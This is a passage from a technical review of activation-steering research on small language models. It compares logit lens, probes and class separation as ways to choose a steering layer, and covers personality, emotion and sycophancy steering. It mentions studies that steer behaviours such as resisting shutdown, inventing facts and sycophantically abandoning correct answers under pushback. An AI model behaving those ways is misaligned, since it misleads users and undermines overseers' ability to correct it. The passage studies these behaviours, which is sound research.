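The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five groups of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. In all five groups, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15, rose sharply from about layer 18, and peaked between layers 23 and 25. To test steering, Billa picked one answer from each group, such as "November", and computed a steering vector as the mean difference in activations between prompts with that answer and the other prompts. Billa then added the vector to the activations for the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

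Across the 26 layers, the steering effect correlated with lens accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the group. Both increase with depth, and correcting for this lowered the correlation over all five groups from 0.78 to about 0.51. Steering at the second-to-last layer would have given 79 to 100% of the best layer's effect in every group. The lens does add information, but much of its success on this model comes from favoring late layers.

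### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Billa's highest correlations are across concepts rather than across layers. The first attempt used groups that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, and gave a correlation of 0.18. Billa then wrote 25 families of prompts that were more uniform, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and even or odd. Each answer had about 88 prompts, built from the same few templates. For the 24 families that allowed a steering test, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

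Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read. In Gemma, lens accuracy never exceeded 10% for half of the 24 families, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.024 in those families. Excluding families by this cutoff lowered the correlation to 0.52 in Gemma and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B, but raised it from 0.86 to 0.93 in Qwen-1.5B. In the two larger models, it fell only slightly, to about 0.85. Since each small model had only 9 to 12 families left, the true correlation in Gemma could be anywhere from about zero to 0.84. Very low lens accuracy is therefore a good sign that steering will have little effect, but it is less clear how well lens accuracy ranks the other families in small models.

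The length of the steering vector may also have contributed. Billa seems to have added each mean difference without rescaling it, and its length was 112.5 for Europe and Asia but only 2.4 for natural and artificial. A concept that barely changes the hidden state therefore got a very short steering vector, so it's unsurprising that steering had no effect.

There is a simple reason why the lens should work near the end of the model. If the remaining layers do little, adding $v$ to the hidden state changes the score of token $t$ by roughly

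$$(W_U)_t \cdot v$$

where $(W_U)_t$ is the row for that token. In the notation used earlier, the gradient $g$ for that token's score is then just its row of the unembedding matrix, and the lens measures whether the concept lines up with it. The even/odd family is an instructive exception. Lens accuracy reached 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa put the steering vector itself through the unembedding matrix, the target word "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens.

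The result also held for generated text in a small demonstration. Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering at layer 13 made the model place Big Ben in Paris. Steering at the middle layer, where the lens could not decode the answer, did not change the text.

### Absent, present and aligned

Billa combines the lens with a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that corrects the hidden state before the unembedding matrix is applied, and uses the two to define three regimes.

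| Regime | Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Predicted result of steering along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | fails | fails | fails, as would any other method |
| Present but not aligned with the output | succeeds | fails | fails, though other methods might work |
| Aligned with the output | succeeds | succeeds | works |

The middle regime matters most for probing. In Gemma, the nonlinear probe decoded the right answer for most of the sequence prompts by layer 1, while the lens did not reach 10% until layer 19. The corresponding layers were 7 and 22 for geography, and 11 and 21 for arithmetic. Steering at layer 13 raised the target's probability by at most 0.006 in any group.

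The nonlinear probe could have exceeded 70% accuracy at layer 15 in at most three of the five groups, because its best accuracy at any layer was 65% for word changes and 63% for analogies. Billa writes that it did so in all five. For word changes and analogies, the lens reached its threshold one to three layers before the nonlinear probe did, so these two groups show no gap between presence and alignment.

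The probe got every geography prompt right at its best layer, although Gemma answered only 60% of them correctly. The probe must have learned some of the geography from its training examples, so its success at an early layer may be weak evidence of what Gemma had computed by then.

The unembedding matrix reads only one set of directions, and a concept can be linear along others, so the middle regime also does not show that the information is nonlinear, contrary to Billa's suggestion. The prediction for the absent regime is also too strong, because replacing "Wednesday" with "Friday" in the early hidden states could change the eventual answer even though the model has not yet computed one.

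### When the best probe picks the wrong layer

Ordinary trained probes provide direct evidence that the concepts were linearly readable in the early layers. Billa's logistic regression was more than 93% accurate in cross-validation at every layer in all five groups, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

In three groups, Billa had enough examples to steer at the layer where the trained probe did best:

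| Target answer | Effect at the trained probe's best layer | Effect at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| "November" | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| "Spanish" | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| "9" | 0.113 | 0.130 |

Choosing the layer by probe accuracy lost 99% of the available steering effect for "November", 60% for "Spanish" and 13% for "9". Probe accuracy is an unreliable way to choose a layer here, though not useless in every case.

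An imbalance between the groups is a likelier cause than the one Billa gives, which is that logistic regression can separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. Cover's theorem supports Billa's explanation for training examples, but these scores come from held-out ones. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November", so if the probe's task was to pick those out, a probe that never predicted "November" would be 97.7% accurate. Accuracy would then be close to 100% at every layer, and small random differences would determine which layer scored highest. AUROC would have been more informative.

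A more accurate lens can make the choice of layer worse. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer and detects answers two to five layers earlier. In Gemma, the layers it recommended gave 100% of the best effect for geography and 88% for word changes, but 47% for sequences, 8% for analogies and slightly less than nothing for arithmetic. The plain lens got at least 99.7% in every group except geography, where it chose the last layer and got almost nothing. (It chose correctly when Billa excluded the last layer.)

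### The Pythia models

Billa repeated the comparison on five Pythia models, which differ mainly in size. The steering effect in the table is the largest rise in the target's probability, averaged over 23 families.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak lens accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Families with lens accuracy above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
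| Average steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The lens reads more concepts in larger models, up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Billa says that the number of steerable concepts grows from five to nine, but this count depends only on lens accuracy. The steering effect follows no clear trend with model size. It is about 3.4 times as large at 6.9 billion parameters as at 160 million, but it is as large in the 410-million-parameter model as in the largest one. The correlation is weakest in the smallest model, where the lens can read few of the concepts.

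All of these tasks have a single correct token, and nobody has tested the predictor on a disposition. A hedge can begin with "I think", "Probably" or "As far as I know", so there is no single token to track with the lens. Refusal in Qwen3-1.7B might be an exception, since nearly all of its refusals begin with "As". But Kazei found that a refusal opening often doesn't lead to a refusal, so the layer that best controls the first word might not be the best one for controlling the rest of the response.

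### Emotions in generated text

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep in which the model had to write up to 80 tokens. They studied three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images in one residual stream. One of them, Phi-4-Multimodal, counts as small here because its language model has 3.8 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues trained probes to recognise five emotions in audio and images, then scored them by their accuracy on text, so a probe could not easily succeed by detecting emotional words. The steering vector was the mean difference between emotional and neutral examples, after they removed the two main directions of variation in the dataset. They scaled every intervention to 12% of the hidden state's length, which makes the layers comparable. A separate classifier then measured how strongly the generated text expressed the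 target emotion. The sweep took 16,800 responses in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B alone.

The table gives the best layers, with their depth as a fraction of the whole model.

| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Best steering layer | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

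The best layer for probing was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for steering. It came earlier than the best steering layer in MiniCPM and later in the other two models. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided to count the probing and steering curves as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion, and none met the second. Layers with better probes therefore tended to steer better, but the layer with the best probe was a poor guide to the best layer for steering.

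In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares steering at one layer with steering at four. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. That ratio is very uncertain, since the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. A larger sweep confirmed that steering at layer 18 works, with an effect of 0.19.

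The gap is less surprising because Qwen's probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering was strongest. A researcher who chose the first layer with near-maximum probe accuracy, instead of the layer with the maximum, would have picked the best layer for steering in this model. This rule was chosen after seeing the result, so it would need testing on other models.

Wang and colleagues call the steering zone an architectural invariant because all three steering peaks lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the network's depth. Three models are too few to establish this, since peaks placed at random would lie at least that close together about 17% of the time. The evidence from MiniCPM is weaker still, because steering it at four layers in that zone had no clear effect on joy (0.02, with an interval that includes zero).

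They also propose that for steering to work at a layer, a probe must be able to read the emotion there, and enough later layers must remain to turn the change into words. With two adjustable thresholds for each model, this formula predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen, within one layer in Phi-4, and nine layers too early in MiniCPM. The MiniCPM error is the most informative result, because two adjustable thresholds make it easy to match a single peak.

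The timing in Qwen conflicts with Billa's rule. The emotion word typically entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens only at layer 23, after the steering peak, and by layer 25 steering had almost no effect. Choosing the steering layer by when the word appeared in the logit lens would therefore have meant steering too late.

### Speech models

Correlations between the two curves vary even more in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. There, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech recognition models with 24 layers each. Their probes detected a speaker's sex, age or accent, and they steered the hidden states of one group towards those of a group with fewer transcription errors. The correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the reduction in errors depended on the combination:

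| Model and attribute | Direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | probe weights | −0.29 |
| Whisper, sex | mean difference | 0.00 |
| HuBERT, age (Speech Accent Archive) | probe weights | 0.51 |
| HuBERT, age (Common Voice) | mean difference | 0.64 |

For the mean difference in Whisper, the best layers were 9 for probing and 23 for steering. In HuBERT on Common Voice, they were 13 and 12. These are speech models rather than language models, and steering was judged by transcription errors rather than by the attribute the probe detected. The largest improvement among the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues retested was also only 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, some of the variation in the correlations is probably noise, although a correlation of 0.64 over 25 positions is unlikely to arise by chance.

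### What happens to a push in later layers

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening they were. Linear probes predicted the ratings best at around layer 9. But when they shifted the hidden states along the probe's weights for happiness at one such layer, the ratings did not change. Probes at later layers predicted higher happiness at first, but the increase disappeared after a few layers. When they shifted the hidden states at every layer from 7 to 14, the increase lasted to the output.

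Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the later layers correct the intervention. The arithmetic of the residual stream allows another explanation. If $F(h)$ is what the next layer adds to a hidden state $h$, a push of $\alpha v$ leaves this difference after that layer:

$$\alpha v + \big[F(h + \alpha v) - F(h)\big]$$

If the layer did not respond to $\alpha v$, the term in brackets would be zero and $\alpha v$ would remain in the stream. A correction means that the term in brackets cancels part of $\alpha v$. But each later probe has its own weights, and if they hardly overlap with $v$, its score will return to normal even though $\alpha v$ is still there. Measuring the difference along the original $v$ at each later layer would distinguish this case from a correction.

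Steering at eight layers also applies a much larger total intervention than steering at one. A single intervention at eight times the strength would have shown whether spreading the steering across layers matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, four interventions had 3.6 times the effect of one at layer 18, which is no more than one would expect from the added strength.

The fading also depended on the choice of direction. Steering along the mean difference at a single layer did change Llama's ratings, which fits the earlier finding that the mean difference usually steers better than a probe's weights. It affected the other emotions less than the probe direction did, but its largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller.

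The speech models show a similar contrast, except for Whisper. In Wav2Vec2, a push along probe weights at layer 4 made the next layer's probe classify 99.9% of male speakers as female, up from 8.1%. By the last layer, the figure was 40.6% with the push and 39.7% without it, and transcription had become slightly worse. In HuBERT, a push along the mean difference between age groups was still clearly visible at the last layer. In Whisper, a push along probe weights also lasted, with 96.5% of male speakers classified as female at the end of the encoder. But a lasting shift isn't necessarily useful, since Whisper's errors fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

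### Choosing a layer by class separation

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about using hidden states to choose a layer. It studied five behaviours closer to dispositions (sycophancy, corrigibility, inventing facts, resisting shutdown, and preferring small immediate rewards) in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

Instead of training a probe, they measured how well the training examples separate along the steering vector itself. If $\kappa$ is an example's position along the mean difference, then

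$$d' = \frac{|\bar{\kappa}_+ - \bar{\kappa}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations within the two classes. This is the separation in standard deviations from the earlier discussion of detectors, and it costs almost nothing to compute once the steering vector exists.

Hundia and colleagues steered at each layer from 10 to 31 at five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the largest $d'$ takes five runs, and they measured what share of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model this recovered. They also tried the three layers with the largest $d'$ and kept whichever did best on validation examples. The table gives the median shares over the models and behaviours where steering helped.

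| Task and hidden states used | Layer with the largest $d'$ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are good results, particularly for free text, where earlier predictors had little support. There were also some failures. With hidden states from the last prompt token, the top layer raised Llama's score for inventing facts from 0.28 to 0.44, while the best layer raised it to 0.97. In the multiple-choice test for sycophancy, the top layer lowered Llama's score from 0.86 to 0.82.

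It is hard to say how much of the success comes from $d'$. Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers because earlier work had found them hard to steer, which ruled out many poor choices. They compared the layer chosen using $d'$ with the best layer, but not with one chosen by a fixed rule, such as always steering halfway through the model. The second-to-last layer did surprisingly well in Billa's experiment, so a simple rule might do well here too.

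A larger $d'$ also doesn't guarantee a better vector when the vectors are built in different ways. At the last prompt token, $d'$ reached 15.6 to 29.3, compared with at most 6.9 for averages over the response, yet it predicted the best layer slightly less well. The system prompt with the trait instruction was still in the context there, so the hidden states may have separated so well because they encoded that instruction, as in many of the contrast sets described earlier. The measure is useful for comparing layers within one experiment, but not for deciding which experiment found the better vector.

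### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less when expressed on the same scale, so the table gives each rule's steering effect as a share of the best single layer's effect.

| Source | Rule for choosing the layer | Task | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | best trained probe | one-word answers | 1%, 40% and 87% |
| Billa | best logit lens, last layer excluded | one-word answers | at least 99.6% |
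| Wang and colleagues | best trained probe | joy in generated text | 14% |
| Hundia and colleagues | largest $d'$ | multiple choice | 83% (median) |
| Hundia and colleagues | largest $d'$, averaged over the response | free text | 89% (median) |

Some of the difference comes from the measure. $d'$ keeps rising after the classes are well separated, when accuracy and AUROC have levelled off. For Gaussian scores, a $d'$ of 5 gives an AUROC of 0.9998, and a $d'$ of 10 gives practically 1. In the multiple-choice tests, three of the five behaviours had a maximum $d'$ between 5 and 10, so AUROC would barely have distinguished their best layers.

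The comparison also depends on the direction used. A trained probe may use any direction that separates the examples, even one that has little to do with the steering vector. Hundia and colleagues instead measured separation along the steering vector itself. But weak separation along the mean difference doesn't rule out steering, as Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vector for Gemma showed.

The task probably explains why the best steering layers were late for Billa and earlier for the others. Billa always steered towards the same word, and a vector can raise one word's score directly just before the output. The multiple-choice answers in Hundia and colleagues' study were also single tokens, but the sycophantic answer was A half the time and B the other half, so a sycophancy vector can't work by promoting one letter. It has to act early enough for the model to match the sycophantic answer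 to its letter, and the best layers in Llama and Qwen were mostly between 11 and 18. A joy vector can't rely on a single word either, because joy can be expressed in many. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by steering the same model towards a fixed word and a varying one.

If it is right, humility should be easiest to steer around the middle of a model or a little later, because the right wording depends on the question. In a small model, an engineer may not need a shortcut to find the best layer to steer. Trying 28 layers at five strengths on 100 questions means 14,000 short responses, which a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters can generate quickly. Judging them takes the most work, because someone has to check whether each answer is correct and whether it is hedged. Using $d'$ to narrow the search to three layers would cut the number of responses to 1,500.

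## Steering experiments on traits in small models

Finding a layer where a curiosity vector raises a judge's score isn't enough to show that the vector is useful. Adding it may also have made the text incoherent or damaged the model's knowledge. A random vector or the words "be curious" in the prompt might have worked just as well. Steering experiments differ a lot in how many of these problems they rule out.

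### Four tests of usable steering

As the steering multiplier goes from negative to positive, the trait should become steadily stronger, and both ends should differ from the unsteered model. A one-sided effect is harder to interpret. For example, if a model hedges more when steered either toward or away from humility, the cause is probably the disturbance from steering and not humility.

**Coherence.** Steered text should stay readable, but stronger steering makes this harder. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that tripling the strength of one vector in Llama 3.1 70B raised the model's accuracy in expressing the intended emotion from 39% to 92%, but lowered coherence from 4.1 to 1.6 on a five-point scale. Coherence without steering was 4.6. A judge who scored only emotion would have picked the strongest steering. Cadile's Dolphin model also became incoherent when steered away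 from empathy, repeating the word "move".

Ratings of text quality can depend on the trait being steered. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that steering Llama 3 8B towards low conscientiousness lowered its fluency rating by 1.3 points, while steering towards high conscientiousness raised it by 0.1. Steering towards high neuroticism lowered the rating by 0.9 points, and steering towards low neuroticism raised it by 0.7. Pushing a model away from its trained character may damage its writing, or the judge may give lower marks to unpleasant characters.

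Steering a trait should leave unrelated skills unchanged, but it can alter them even when the text reads well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that models steered towards high openness beat the same models steered towards low openness on seven of eight benchmarks.

A steering vector should outperform a random vector of the same length, which shows how much any disturbance changes the behaviour. It should also outperform a plain prompt, because a prompt is much easier to write. In *FATE-5* (2026), human raters comparing the methods on Llama 3 8B found that steering expressed the intended personality more accurately than prompting, but that prompting produced the most natural dialogue. On a phone, a vector that only matched a prompt could still be useful because it takes up no context.

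### The Big Five in small Llama models

*The Steerable Self* compares three ways of changing the Big Five personality traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models: adding the mean difference, adding a probe's weights, and directional ablation. Adding the mean difference gave the most consistent response to dose in both directions and raised the judge's average score by about 25% at the best layer. The other two methods produced no reliable change.

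All three methods peaked at the same layers, so a bad choice of layer doesn't explain why probe steering failed. The result fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probe weights usually steer less well than the mean difference, and extends it from truthfulness and sentiment to personality in smaller models. The 25% increase is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean a rise from 2 to 2.5 or from 4 to 5.

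The failure of ablation is weaker evidence about the direction. Ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Ablation sets every state's coordinate along $v$ to zero, so there is no strength to vary. Its effect also depends on where zero lies relative to the averages for the trait. If extraverted responses average 12 along $v$ and introverted ones average 8, ablation moves both far below the introverted average. If the averages are 2 and −2, it moves both to the midpoint. Ablation is useful for testing whether a model depends on a direction, but it is not a reliable way to turn a trait up and down.

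Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, seems to describe the same experiments and breaks the results down by trait. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. Sheta also writes that adding the mean difference reliably raised and lowered all five traits, which is hard to reconcile with the neuroticism result unless neuroticism changed consistently but very little. Sheta reports that probe steering and ablation achieved "partial control at best", a slightly more favorable assessment than the one in *The Steerable Self*.

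### Detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of steering methods on a small model, *AXBENCH*. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a larger language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses without it. Each method used these examples to find a direction, except for the sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had already trained.

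The detection test asked whether a passage contained the concept. It included some deliberately difficult passages that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, Gemma followed everyday instructions while the experimenters added the direction, and a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$), and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

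$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a model that endlessly repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero. For each concept, the experimenters tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one using five instructions, and reported the score on five others.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector jointly for detection and steering.

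| Method | Detection AUROC, layer 10 | Detection AUROC, layer 20 | Steering score, layer 10 | Steering score, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | not tested | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
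| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | cannot steer | cannot steer |

The linear probe and the mean difference were almost equally good detectors, but the mean difference had two to three times the probe's steering score. The sparse autoencoder feature was a much worse detector than the probe but steered better. Across the eight methods that produce a vector, the rank correlation between detection and steering was 0.36 at layer 10 and about 0.24 at layer 20. With only eight methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so an engineer could not have used the detection scores to choose a steering method.

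None of the steering scores is high. A mean of 0.30 out of 2 could result, for instance, from one response in five scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero. Even prompting scored only about 0.7 in the small model, compared with 1.07 in Gemma 2 9B, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 or below. The gap between steering and prompting is therefore smaller in the small model, mainly because that model follows the prompt less well.

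ReFT-r1 may steer well because, unlike a probe or a mean difference, it depends on the gradient $g$. It is trained partly to make the desired text more likely, and that training signal passes back through the later layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the vector trained only to steer had the same signal and did worst. The steering test changed that vector's length from the one it had learned in training, which may have hurt its performance.

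For every method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as steering strength increased. At layer 10, the concept became more present in the output and then less so as strength increased, while at layer 20 its presence mostly kept rising. The strengths were multiples of the largest activation along each direction, so the size of the push differed between methods. A probe's weights tend to point in directions where hidden states vary little, so its pushes may have been smaller. Choosing the best of 14 strengths should have partly compensated for this difference.

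These concepts are mostly things to mention, not ways to behave. Making a model mention a bridge should be easier than making it check its own work, so the low scores are discouraging for dispositions. However, some of the 500 concepts are narrow features of text that don't fit naturally into an answer to an everyday question, while persistence would fit into nearly any answer.

### Averages that hide reversals

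Steering can work on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each test question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. For each question, they recorded the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities), with and without steering.

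On average, steering raised the gap in favour of the matching answer, but it lowered the gap on about a third of the questions. The share of questions where it lowered the gap ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. If the effects for a behaviour are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this share is $\Phi(-m/s)$. A share of one third then corresponds to an average effect of only 0.43 standard deviations, and a share of 3% to about 1.9.

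More training data would not have fixed the problem. Vectors computed from 200 or more examples of the same behaviour had pairwise cosines above 0.99, and the main experiments used 250. The reversals must therefore come from differences between test questions. The gradient $g$ can point in a different direction for each question, and a single vector works on every question only if it overlaps positively with all of the gradients. For example, a humility vector might encourage hedging after a question about history and discourage it after a question about arithmetic.

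Some of the reversals may be harmless, because any drop in the gap counts as one, even if it is small or leaves the model's answer unchanged. The measure also can't distinguish a behaviour with many slight reversals from one with fewer large ones.

Reversals were rarer for behaviours that scored well on the two measures from Braun's thesis, separation along the mean difference and agreement among the individual differences. The two measures are correlated, so it's unclear whether both are necessary. The test covered only multiple-choice answers from one 7-billion-parameter model.

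### Standing firm and attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, ran steering experiments on sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, a scripted user said that it didn't sound right and asked whether the model was sure. Without steering, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

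Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish sycophantic from firm replies using activations from the residual stream, the multilayer perceptrons (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time), and the individual attention heads. In Gemma, the residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation probes had hardly beaten chance in two smaller models, but they used the hidden state before the reply, whereas Genadi and colleagues' examples include the reply itself. One example begins with an apology and another with "I understand your doubt, but actually", so the wording alone reveals the label. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, which also suggests that the probes could rely on simple cues.

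Steering along the residual-stream probe's weights had erratic effects that did not increase steadily with steering strength, and it often degraded the generated text. Steering the attention heads whose probes were most accurate worked much better. Within a moderate range of strengths, it raised or lowered Gemma's rate of sycophancy fairly steadily.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. They are enough to calculate how often each model kept a correct first answer and how often it corrected a wrong one after being challenged.

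| Method | Gemma: correct answers kept | Gemma: wrong answers corrected | Llama: correct answers kept | Llama: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51 of 86 (59%) | 19 of 78 (24%) | 41 of 85 (48%) | 20 of 79 (25%) |
| System prompt | 61 of 103 (59%) | 18 of 61 (30%) | 60 of 96 (63%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |
| Random directions in heads | 45 of 82 (55%) | 25 of 82 (30%) | 51 of 89 (57%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
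| Probe in residual stream | 50 of 85 (59%) | 27 of 79 (34%) | 48 of 86 (56%) | 16 of 78 (21%) |
| Probes in heads | 59 of 90 (66%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 63 of 84 (75%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |

For Llama, the improvement from 48% to 75% is far too large to be due to chance. It is also clearly larger than the effect of random directions in the heads, and probably larger than the effect of the system prompt. The residual-stream probe did no better than the random directions. For Gemma, the improvement from 59% to 66% could easily be noise.

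A model that refused to change any answer would keep all its correct ones, so Llama's corrections of wrong answers also matter. If steering had made Llama less willing to change its answers by the same amount in log-odds whether they were correct or wrong, it would have corrected only about 8 of the 80 wrong answers, but it corrected 18. Steering therefore seems to have made Llama firmer mainly when it was right, which is what the virtue of standing firm requires. The numbers are small, and a general improvement in second answers could have produced the same pattern.

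The effect also went beyond politeness. In one example, Gemma correctly said that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When challenged, the unsteered model apologised and changed its answer, while the steered model apologised just as profusely but repeated the correct answer.

Genadi and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength by a grid search, which could inflate the result if the search used the same test questions. They then applied the best settings, unchanged, to two other benchmarks. In Llama, steering lowered sycophancy from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The system prompt lowered it to 58.3% and 49.6%. In Gemma, steering lowered sycophancy from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but hardly changed it on ARC. The effect therefore carries over to other benchmarks,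 though in Llama it was much weaker than on TruthfulQA and no longer clearly better than a prompt.

### What steering a head does

The contrast between heads and residual stream is less fundamental than it looks. A head produces a short vector $z$, and the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$ before adding it to the residual stream. Adding a steering vector $u$ to the head's output gives

$$W(z + \alpha u) = Wz + \alpha\,Wu$$

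Steering a head adds the constant vector $\alpha Wu$ to the residual stream at that layer. Good steering directions for standing firm evidently exist in Llama's residual stream, but the probe trained on that stream failed to find them. Wu and colleagues saw the same problem with concepts, and here it occurs with a disposition.

The head experiment also intervened at several layers, whereas the main residual-stream experiment changed one layer at a time. Intervening at several layers may have helped, but it isn't enough by itself. Random directions in the heads worked less well, and steering four layers of multilayer perceptrons in Llama cut the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

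The 32 heads with the most accurate probes in Gemma attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering makes the model give less weight to these parts of the conversation. Any such effect must be indirect, because adding a vector to a head's output changes what that head contributes but not where it attends. Heads in later layers may then attend differently.

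They also tried a two-layer neural network as a probe. It found strong signals in more of Gemma's heads than the linear probe did, but its direction steered Gemma less well. This is weak evidence about whether the representation is linear, because they used the weights of the network's final layer as the steering vector. Those weights apply to the outputs of the network's first layer, which mix the head's coordinates, and not to the head's coordinates themselves.

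Another comparison bears on whether standing firm is distinct from truthfulness. Steering Gemma along a direction for true answers improved both its first and second answers but did not reduce how often it gave in. The weights for sycophancy and truthfulness had an average cosine of −0.22 within each head. The two directions therefore overlap slightly, with opposite signs as expected, and affect behaviour differently.

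### Interest, focus and impulsivity

Martorell and Bianchi (2026) report a more positive result in *Don't Ask*. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, including four small ones (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Gemma 3 1B and 4B). Three of these traits are close to the dispositions in earlier sections, since interest resembles curiosity, focus resembles persistence, and impulsivity is roughly the opposite of deliberateness.

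Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as one for an interested assistant and one for a bored assistant. (The prompts for focus and distraction had to forbid stage directions, such as an assistant pretending to check its phone.) The experimenters averaged the hidden states over each response and computed a direction whose coordinate $j$ is

$$v_j \propto \frac{\bar{h}^{+}_j - \bar{h}^{-}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

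where $\sigma_j^2$ is the average variance of that coordinate within the two groups. This is the Fisher discriminant without the correction for correlations between coordinates. The scaling matters in Gemma 3, where one coordinate has a huge variance. With a plain mean difference, the separation between the two groups collapsed or even reversed over whole ranges of layers.

To validate the probes, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model on 20 user messages at three strengths, once in each direction. A separate language model then judged which of the two responses better expressed the trait. It chose the intended response 63 to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, and beat chance for every model and trait. If each figure combines all 60 comparisons, a direction unrelated to the trait would usually score between 37 and 63%, so the weakest results are barely distinguishable from chance.

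In a separate check, they told the models to express one extreme of a trait, removed that instruction from the context, and scored the resulting text with the probe. Scores were higher for the intended extreme in all 32 combinations of model and trait, and the difference was significant in 31. The probes could not have detected the instruction, but they could have detected its effect on the wording.

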